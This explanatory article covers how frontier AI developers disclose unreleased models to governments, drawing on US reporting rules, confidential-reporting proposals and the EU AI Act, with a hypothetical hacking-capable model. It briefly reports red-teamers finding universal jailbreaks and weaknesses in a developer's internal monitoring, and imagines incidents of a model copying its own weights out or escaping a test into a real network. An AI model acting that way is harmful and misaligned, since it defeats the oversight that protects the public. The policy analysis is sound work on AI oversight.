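# Disclosure of unreleased frontier AI capabilities to governments and the public

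## What developers know that governments and citizens do not

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They test and use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before the public can try them, and they never release some models. An *unreleased model* is one that a developer has not made available to the public, although a few partners or officials may have access. Disclosure means telling a government or the public what such a model can do. The law now requires some disclosure, but much of the rest is voluntary.

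A model's abilities can matter to outsiders well before its release. If a model can break into well-defended computer networks, the people who defend them face a risk as soon as it gains that ability, because someone could steal the model, an insider could misuse it, or a rival's model may soon be able to do the same. The question is who outside the company should know, how soon, and how much harm to the company and to security is acceptable.

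### From training to release

Developers create a model through a training run, in which large numbers of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model until it predicts text well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, write code and carry out long tasks. Laws often measure a run by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used, but this is only a rough guide to capability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that letting a finished model compute for longer on each task can raise its abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests.

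According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company keeps a model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. Once staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. The company adds protections against misuse at scale when it releases the model to customers.

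Between research and release comes *internal deployment*, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. Staff may have the model write code, generate training data or run experiments for the next model. The version they use is often not the one that customers later get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code or launch training runs. They also doubt that internal deployment has a clear starting date. A company can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, with no single moment that a regulator could identify as the start.

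Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve it for systems available only to their developer. Charnock and colleagues include models that are also on sale, since the company may still be using a released model for sensitive work internally. The wider definition seems more useful for disclosure, because outsiders can learn from a release what the model can do for them, but very little about what the developer is doing with it.

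Developers keep models internal for months before release, according to AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and was still months from release. Anthropic's staff likewise used Claude Mythos Preview widely before the company officially announced it. Part of the delay is for safety testing, which few people would want to shorten. Part is for ordinary product work, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says includes filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in skills such as slide design that the company's own researchers do not need. Developers also delay release for commercial advantage, since a developer that sells a tool for speeding up AI research also sells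 it to competitors.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this commercial motive to prevail. The *capability lead* is the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model outsiders can examine. It can be measured in months or in performance, and one can grow while the other stays the same. AI Frontiers cited a 2025 estimate that the length of software task an AI system can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model with a three-month lead can complete tasks about a third longer. If the doubling time halved, the same lead would mean tasks about 80% longer. Patel thinks the lead in months will grow too, because preparing a release takes time away from work on the next model. Stix and colleagues likewise expect that some of the most capable systems may never be used outside the companies that built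 them. These forecasts are based on developers' incentives, and revenue from customers is an incentive to release models. Still, a government takes a risk if its plans assume that every strong model will soon reach the market.

### What a release gives away

Once a model is on sale, the developer no longer controls what others learn about it. Users post its failures, researchers run their own tests, reporters write about it and competitors measure it against their own products. Kwon and Casper stress that this information reaches regulators whether or not the company cooperates. The developer also learns from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring among the sources for the company's risk assessments. A developer's knowledge before release is therefore incomplete, and anything it tells a government at that stage is partly an estimate.

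Outsiders learn almost nothing about an internal model unless the company publishes something, such as a theorem the model has proved, or employees talk. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Such reporting can prompt officials to ask questions, but it cannot replace test results, and it depends on employees who are willing to risk their jobs.

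In other dangerous industries, regulators oversee the work well before anything reaches a customer. Kwon and Casper observe that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. The comparison with AI is limited because a drug under trial remains the same molecule, while developers can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants within weeks. An inspector's findings might therefore be out of date two months later.

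In the meantime, a government risks *policy surprise*, the discovery of an AI capability too late to prepare for it in an orderly way. AI Frontiers describes the same months of internal use as an opportunity, an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for example, could use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get anything as good. For that to happen, someone outside the developer has to know that the buffer period has begun.

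### Four choices in a disclosure rule

A rule to close this gap must specify what starts the duty to disclose (the *trigger*), what the developer must disclose, who receives it, and how long the developer may wait. Common triggers are an amount of training compute, the start of internal use, release, a calendar date, and a *capability threshold*, which is a level of ability, set by a company or a law, at which extra duties or safeguards apply. In *confidential reporting*, the developer reports to a government body that is not allowed to publish what it receives. A *public capability notification* is a public statement that a model, released or not, has reached a given level of ability.

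A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how much these choices matter. Its training run passes a legal compute limit on 20 February. Staff start using it for daily work on 8 March. On 5 April, the company's tests show that Heron can break into well-protected networks without human help. The company releases it with safeguards on 1 September.

| Rule | When officials learn of the hacking ability | When the public learns of it | If the company never releases Heron |
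|---|---|---|---|
| Public report of test results at release | 1 September | 1 September | Nobody learns |
| Confidential notice when training passes the compute limit | Never; on 20 February they learn only of a large training run | Never | Officials know that a large model exists |
| Confidential summary of internal risks at the end of each quarter | 30 June | Never | Officials still learn |
| Test results to officials within 7 days of a crossed threshold, short public notice after 60 days | 12 April | 4 June | Officials and the public still learn |

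Under the compute rule, officials hear soonest but learn the least, because in February nobody, including the developer, knows what Heron will be able to do. Under the quarterly rule, they learn of the 5 April finding 86 days later, because it comes just too late for the March report.

The threshold rule does best on these dates, but it has a weakness the table doesn't show: the company runs the tests. If Heron's developer had put off its hacking tests until August, the clock would not have started until then. Kwon and Casper find a similar problem in existing rules that require a new assessment after a "material" change, because the company decides what is material and can judge each of a long series of small changes immaterial. A fixed date is a sensible backstop. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores (results on standard tests) at each major internal update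 or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

A report can fail because of its content as easily as its timing. The two benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues single out measure skill at AI research and software engineering, and neither would show that Heron can break into networks. Their fuller list therefore also includes any jump in capabilities such as offensive cyber operations, how staff use the model, how long it works without human direction, what safeguards are in place and who has access.

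Company policies already include capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a High threshold, which bars deployment until safeguards are sufficient, and a Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, reporting that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Governments have begun to use thresholds too. US Executive Order 14409 applies to any *covered frontier model*, defined as one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold, but that threshold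 is classified, so the public cannot tell where it is set.

Patel would drop most of this and rely on release itself. Under his proposal, no model could help to build its successor until it had been in public use for at least 90 days. Heron's developer could not have used it for AI research before 30 November. His main argument, which is hard to answer, is that a model too risky for the public is surely too risky to put in charge of making the next one. However, the plan is incomplete as a means of disclosure, because Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so as not to help foreign rivals. The public could then examine the model's other abilities thoroughly, but not its ability to do advanced AI research, which worries him most.

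### Notice, results and access

Officials who know about a model may know very different things. They may have *notice*, meaning they have been told that a capability exists. They may have *results*, meaning scores and an account of how the developer obtained them. Or they may have *access*, meaning they can try the model themselves.

The others depend on notice, though it sounds like the least of these. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in laws that let regulators demand code, data or models, because the regulator must already know what to ask for and from whom. Even a register of developers does not solve this, since it identifies the companies but not the models they are running. The Astra announcements gave every government enough information to start asking.

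With results, an official can judge how serious the matter is, but only within the limits of what the developer chose to measure and report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted his admission that in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Summaries are even weaker evidence, because an agency that receives one without the underlying data has little choice but to take the company's word.

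Outsiders with access to a developer's systems can find weaknesses that the developer has missed and so could not have reported. The main government bodies that carry out *pre-release testing*, the evaluation of a model by outsiders before its release, are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and had become CAISSI by November 2026. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The government testers found several ways to get past the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR, an independent group that tests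 AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered weaknesses that the company had not found.

Such access is becoming more common, mostly on terms that the companies set. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other research organisations would work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under agreed rules on conflicts of interest and on when they may publish. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The US government has so far preferred a voluntary approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported an agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Whether legislators and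 voters learn what evaluators find depends on the rules for publication.

### What disclosure costs

Developers have real commercial and security reasons to keep quiet about their internal models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of an internal model can reveal a new training run long before release, or show rivals how a company divides its computing power. News that one developer has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign power trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal an internal model, because models are months old by the time they are released, and that publicly announcing a breakthrough shows potential thieves which company to attack.

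Charnock and colleagues propose splitting the disclosure. The public would get a high-level summary, regulators and trusted outside reviewers would get the sensitive detail through secure channels, and some facts would become public after a short delay. They concede that this cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the report contains, although letting regulators act on what they learn is arguably the purpose of reporting. Stix and colleagues also favour restricting access, with full documentation going only to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Confidential reporting would deal with a large part of the commercial and security objections, but citizens and most legislators would still know about as much as they did before.

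## The 2023 US reporting rule and early proposals for confidential reporting

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required frontier developers to tell the federal government about powerful models before releasing them. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In 2023 and 2024, researchers also published designs for confidential reporting. The order and these designs contain an early and fairly complete case for telling officials about a dangerous model without telling the public.

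### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if safeguards prevented users from accessing these abilities.

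The order used training compute as a stand-in for these abilities until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Running at that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum, but the reports would still have shown officials roughly where someone could train a reportable model within weeks.

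A developer had to describe any training it was planning or carrying out, and how it protected that work from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

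The reporting duty covered planned training, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. The requirement to report test results was weaker because it did not oblige companies to run any tests.

### The legal basis

Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the connection between AI and defence in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing the strongest models, how reliable the models were and how well the companies protected them. It also needed warning of abilities that an enemy could use against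 the United States.

Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the reporting duty went beyond the law's text and history. Some Republicans in Congress agreed, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) raised the same concern, although it called for more reporting. It noted that governments had historically used this power only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and that a complex duty with no end date might not hold up legally.

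In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was using the Act to require companies to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model", as *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* reported. BIS sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January. The order covered far fewer models than Raimondo described. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, which BIS estimated eight months later exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

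### The draft rule of September 2024

BIS planned to replace the single survey with regular reports. On the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any training run above the threshold during the past quarter or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about training, weights, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

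Training of the hypothetical model Heron passed the compute limit on 20 February. If the company had already planned the run, BIS would have heard of it five weeks earlier, on 15 January. The hacking ability the company found on 5 April would have come up in BIS's questions after the 15 April notice. If BIS had sent those questions the same day, it would have had the answers by 15 May, three and a half months before release. However, the draft set no deadline for BIS to ask, and its list of topics did not mention internal deployment, although officials could have raised it under the heading of other risks to national security.

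The burden looks modest. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, and it estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all of them together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. A stronger objection was to using computing thresholds as the trigger, which Omaar (2024) criticised in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. O'Brien and colleagues called compute a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk, but they accepted it as a first filter for choosing which models officials should look at. That defence works as long as dangerous models stay above the threshold, but it gets weaker as developers learn to build the same capabilities with less training compute.

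The Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing the answers unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence. In a notice about a separate survey of chip companies under the same Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that those companies' answers were also protected from freedom-of-information requests. Even the draft, which mentions the January survey several times, gives none of the companies' answers.

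The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, according to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Because the duty to report came from the president rather than from a statute, a later president could end it by executive order.

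### What officials need to know

Confidential reporting had advocates in Britain before Biden signed the order. Earlier in 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone wrote in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the British government had a "foresight gap": it could not anticipate new AI capabilities, so it made policy in a hurry after each launch, as it had after ChatGPT.

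As a remedy, they proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would submit a *training run report*. A developer would send a first version before training, ideally a month ahead, then update it during training, before release (again with a month's notice) and afterwards. The report would cover the tests the developer had run, the amount of computing power, and the types and location of the chips. One policy manager and two experts in the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence would read the reports and pass recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and national security advisers. Only a few trusted staff would see the full versions.

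Mulani and Whittlestone argued that Britain still needed reports from developers, even though three leading ones had just promised it "early access" to their models. A report can arrive before there is a model to try, include results from tests that the government lacks the skill to run, and contain facts that nobody could discover by using the model. They were probably right, but the earliest reports would mostly have been forecasts.

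By 2024, the proposals had turned to who should receive which information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Kolt worked on at Google DeepMind, proposed giving governments nearly everything, including a model's architecture, training methods and computing resources. Other developers and independent experts would have received information only about test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses, and the safeguards in use. Developers would have received this information only if they also contributed, a principle the paper calls reciprocity.

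In Heron's case, competitors in the scheme could have learned that the model could find and exploit software flaws, without learning how the company had trained it. They could then have tested their own models for the same ability, and knowing it was within reach might have encouraged them to pursue it. Kolt and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting a developer restrict reports of dangerous capabilities to certain agencies. They acknowledged that the categories overlap, since a new method for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard and valuable know-how.

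O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep architecture, training data and training techniques out of all reports, including those for government, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. The disagreement comes from different aims. An agency protecting a power grid needs to know what a model can do and who could get hold of it, but has little use for its architecture. Kolt and colleagues also wanted governments to understand where the technology was heading and to write better rules, which takes more technical detail. An agency could reasonably start with the shorter list and ask for more when it has a reason.

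### From a dangerous finding to a defence

O'Brien and colleagues gave the most detail on what should happen after a report. They borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a computer security practice in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that those responsible can fix it before attackers learn of it. In their version, a *finder* discovers a dangerous capability, a *coordinator* receives and sorts reports, and *defenders* act on them. The coordinator would be a clearinghouse, preferably inside the US government. Defenders would include federal agencies, AI developers, cloud companies and firms in the industries at risk.

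Their main example is a hypothetical model that learns to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The finding would travel as follows:

1. The developer's testers notice the ability partway through a training run, when nobody outside the company has used the model.
2. The company reports it to the coordinator. The report identifies the model and gives the full test results, the safeguards in place and planned, and the computing power behind the model. The law would set a deadline. The paper does not choose one, but it cites the 72 hours that US law allows for reporting certain cyber incidents.
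3. The coordinator's staff confirm that the finding concerns cyberattacks, judge how urgent it is and send it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads a standing group of defenders against cyber threats.
4. CISA verifies the company's test, using expertise that Congress would have funded at the US AI Safety Institute. It finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which can coordinate the whole federal government.
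5. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and limits its deployment.
6. The agencies responsible for energy, water and other sectors work with the developer, using the model itself to find weaknesses so that the systems' owners can repair them. Policymakers also impose stricter security on AI developers to prevent theft.

A year later in the story, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with very little effect.

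This is a best case because everyone does their job, including the owners of old industrial systems who have to install the repairs. Cyber defence also has an advantage over other fields, because an AI that can find flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for a defender. The paper concedes that not every dangerous capability works this way.

In its second, harder example, an AI tool for biology becomes better at designing viruses that would work. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen requests by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and the tool can produce designs that are just as dangerous but look different. Outside researchers discover this while testing the tool before release and tell the developer. If the developer doesn't report the finding, they can go directly to the coordinator through a whistleblower channel. A military laboratory confirms the result.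 Agencies and DNA companies then work on better screening, ask the developer to restrict access, and use the tool to help design vaccines. In this scenario, many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Early warning would still help, but new vaccines and screening methods could easily take longer than that.

The paper estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten leading developers. That is cheap compared with the damage from one successful attack on a power grid. But the estimate leaves out most of the expense, because the laboratories, agencies and companies responding to the reports would have to pay for their own work.

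### The case for telling only officials

Confidential reports would reach people who can interpret them. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that government agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack. A developer can test whether its model answers questions about a pathogen, but an official who has studied real weapons programmes can better judge whether the answers would solve a problem that has held such programmes back. If the same result were published without that judgement, it might cause panic or mean nothing to most readers.

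Secrecy also gives defenders time. If a company announces that its model can break into power stations, attackers learn this at the same time as the people who run the stations. According to the paper, a defence can succeed if attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. By this reasoning, a short public statement about a well-guarded internal model need not ruin the defence, because attackers would still lack the model. The statement could attract thieves, as AI Frontiers warned, so the company's security matters a great deal. Still, the argument supports hiding technical details much more strongly than hiding the existence of a dangerous model.

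One argument for confidential reporting is that companies will tell officials things they would never publish. They fear leaks of trade secrets, bad publicity and lawsuits. Some tests also carry a risk of prosecution. O'Brien and colleagues mention that a tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might break the laws on nuclear secrets and espionage, although how those laws apply to AI is unclear. A protected channel would let the tester report the problem safely. O'Brien and colleagues also thought that companies might have fewer concerns about reporting to the US AI Safety Institute, because its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator.

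Kolt and colleagues added that if test results can be used against a company, it may choose not to test thoroughly. They proposed safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that take part in the reporting scheme. Mulani and Whittlestone likewise suggested assurances about how the government could use the reports. These arguments are plausible, but the evidence is thin. O’Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, and Kolt and colleagues drew comparisons with aviation, healthcare and finance, but neither paper measured whether AI companies are more honest in private. If safe harbours are too broad, a company could also escape responsibility for a danger simply by reporting it.

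### How confidential reporting can fail

An agency is *captured* when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. The risk is high in AI because the companies have most of the information and many of the experts. Under a voluntary scheme like the British pilot, an official who asks awkward questions might get a less detailed report next time. Mulani and Whittlestone's plan to borrow specialists from outside government would have brought in badly needed expertise, but these specialists may hope to work for a developer later. Both 2024 papers said the agency should be independent, and O'Brien and colleagues added that its funding and staffing should protect that independence.

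Confidentiality makes regulatory capture hard to notice, since outsiders cannot compare what a company reported with how the agency responded. The most useful remedy in these proposals is Kolt and colleagues' plan to share reports on risks and safeguards with independent experts from universities and civil society. But those experts would also have to keep the information confidential, so they might see that an agency was being too lenient and be unable to tell the public.

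Verification was another weak point. Kolt and colleagues listed deliberate or accidental misreporting among the main threats to their scheme, and suggested legal penalties and independent auditors as remedies. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted penalties and accuracy checks, but didn't work out how the checks would operate. Some of their interviewees complained that a test designed for one company's model often could not be used on another's. A coordinator comparing reports from two companies might therefore be unable to tell which model was more dangerous.

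The government already had the power to make stronger checks. The Defense Production Act allows it to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but the 2024 draft relied on emailed notices and written answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the government could run its own tests or place auditors inside each leading developer, an early version of the embedded evaluators that companies began to accept in 2026. Such checks matter more when reports are confidential, because a rival or journalist may expose a false public claim, while a false claim in a confidential report will probably go uncorrected unless the agency catches it.

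Officials may also receive an accurate report and do nothing. Agencies already existed for cyberattacks and disease, but in 2024 none was clearly responsible for models that deceive people or act on their own. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the coordinator to handle these cases until another agency took over. Experts they consulted also worried that if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single report will seem urgent, even though the combined increase is large. The agency would also need money to act, and O'Brien and colleagues noted public concern that NIST lacked the funding for its AI safety work.

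In computer security, a researcher whose private warning is ignored can publish the flaw, and that possibility gives the company a reason to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues treated early publication mainly as a danger, because it could alert attackers. They assumed that information about a capability would eventually become public but set no date. A brief public notice on a fixed date, without technical details, would put some of the same pressure on officials while still giving defenders a head start. Such notices would also have helped the 2023 order, because the public had seen so little of what its reporting duty produced that few people could judge what the country was losing when the duty ended.

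### What later laws kept

Later laws contain several of these ideas, though their drafters may not have taken them from these texts. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations, provides for regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and protects whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, and both orders treat advanced models as potential dual-use tools that the government should examine early. Under the 2026 order, however, oversight is voluntary, and developers do not need a licence or advance clearance.

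## The European Union's duty to notify before release

The European Union's AI Act makes notification a statutory duty, so one person cannot revoke it, as President Trump revoked the American order. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a large model once it knows how much computing power the training will take, which is often before training begins. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

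### What Article 52 requires

The Act places extra duties on companies that offer *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and which could therefore cause large-scale harm. Like the American order, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in for ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training takes more than 10^25 operations.

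Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, the developer then has to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a training run, so the developer will usually learn this before the model meets the threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the estimated training compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The developer has to describe what the model can do only if it contests the classification.

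When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties therefore has to reveal far more than one that accepts them. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards these as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

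If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission may classify the model itself and fine the company. It may also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent abilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission can use either power only if it already knows about the model.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If the list is complete, citizens could learn that a large model exists months before its release. However, the article sets no deadline for the first list, and by early December 2026 there was no reliable sign that the Commission had published one. The Commission keeps confidential the information it collects while supervising developers.

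### Estimating compute before training

The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before they start the main training run. The total includes that run, later fine-tuning, and generating any private synthetic (AI-generated) training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one.

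Leaving out the compute used to train the parent model could matter for unreleased models. A company might keep a very large model for itself and use it to build a smaller product that stays below 10^25 floating-point operations. It would have to count the compute the parent used to generate any private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. The Commission could still designate the product because of its abilities, but it would have received no notice about either model.

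Developers may choose how to make the estimate. One formula in the guidelines uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. A second formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, works for many large language models, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of 6 reflects that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

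Suppose that on 1 December, Heron's developer decides to run 50,000 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the company expects to reach 40% of it, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The second formula gives the same figure for a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. That total is twelve times the threshold even before fine-tuning, so the company has to notify the Commission by 15 December.

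Training starts on 24 December, nine days after that deadline. The run passes 10^25 operations on 30 December and 10^26 on 20 February. If the company had planned a much smaller run, kept extending it, and realised only on 30 December that it had passed the threshold, the notice would have been due by 13 January.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. This margin doesn't affect Heron, but it would matter for an estimate of 9 × 10^24, because the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A developer in that position has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if it later expects to pass the threshold.

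A greater weakness is that the threshold is now low. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers, assumed that the rules for systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). More notices about ordinary models make it harder for the Commission to spot an exceptional model.

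### What the Code of Practice adds

Officials learn about a model's abilities mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories agree to send a safety framework, a Model Report and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

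The framework explains how the company assesses and limits risk in general. A signatory must complete it within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. An established developer will usually have one already and need only send updates. The forecasts may be the most useful part for officials. In them, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. For example, Heron's developer might warn in January that it expects to have a model capable of serious cyberattacks by summer. But a company can give broad ranges, and a cautious one could make its forecasts too vague for officials to use in planning.

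The Model Report is much more detailed. It contains all the test results that matter for systemic risk, how the company obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and a description of how it uses the model to develop other models. With this evidence, officials could begin to check the company's conclusions. However, the report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

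| Date | What happens at Heron's developer | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The company estimates the compute for its planned run | Notice of the compute estimate by 15 December |
| 12 January | The company completes its framework, on the last permitted day | The framework by about 19 January |
| 8 March | Staff start using Heron for daily work | Nothing |
| 5 April | Tests show that Heron can break into well-protected networks | Nothing |
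| 1 September | The company releases Heron | The Model Report, or an interim report followed by the full one by about 22 September |

The AI Office learns of a large training run before it starts, but may have to wait 149 days to hear about the hacking ability. It might get some indication sooner, because signatories normally have to update the reports on their most capable released models every six months and outline how their future models may differ. The AI Office also encourages informal cooperation during training. Neither arrangement requires the company to report its April test results.

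Incident reports can arrive much faster. The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to an outside system
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

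Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. These duties cover a model's whole life, including before release, but a dangerous ability is not in itself an incident. The company would have nothing to report under these rules if Heron broke into a simulated network during a test, but the five-day limit could apply if Heron escaped from the test and broke into a real company's network.

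### Models that never reach the market

These dates assume that the developer plans to sell Heron. If it plans to keep the model for its own staff, it is unclear whether the Act applies.

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on its definitions. *Placing on the market* means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, a company could use Heron internally for years without telling the Commission.

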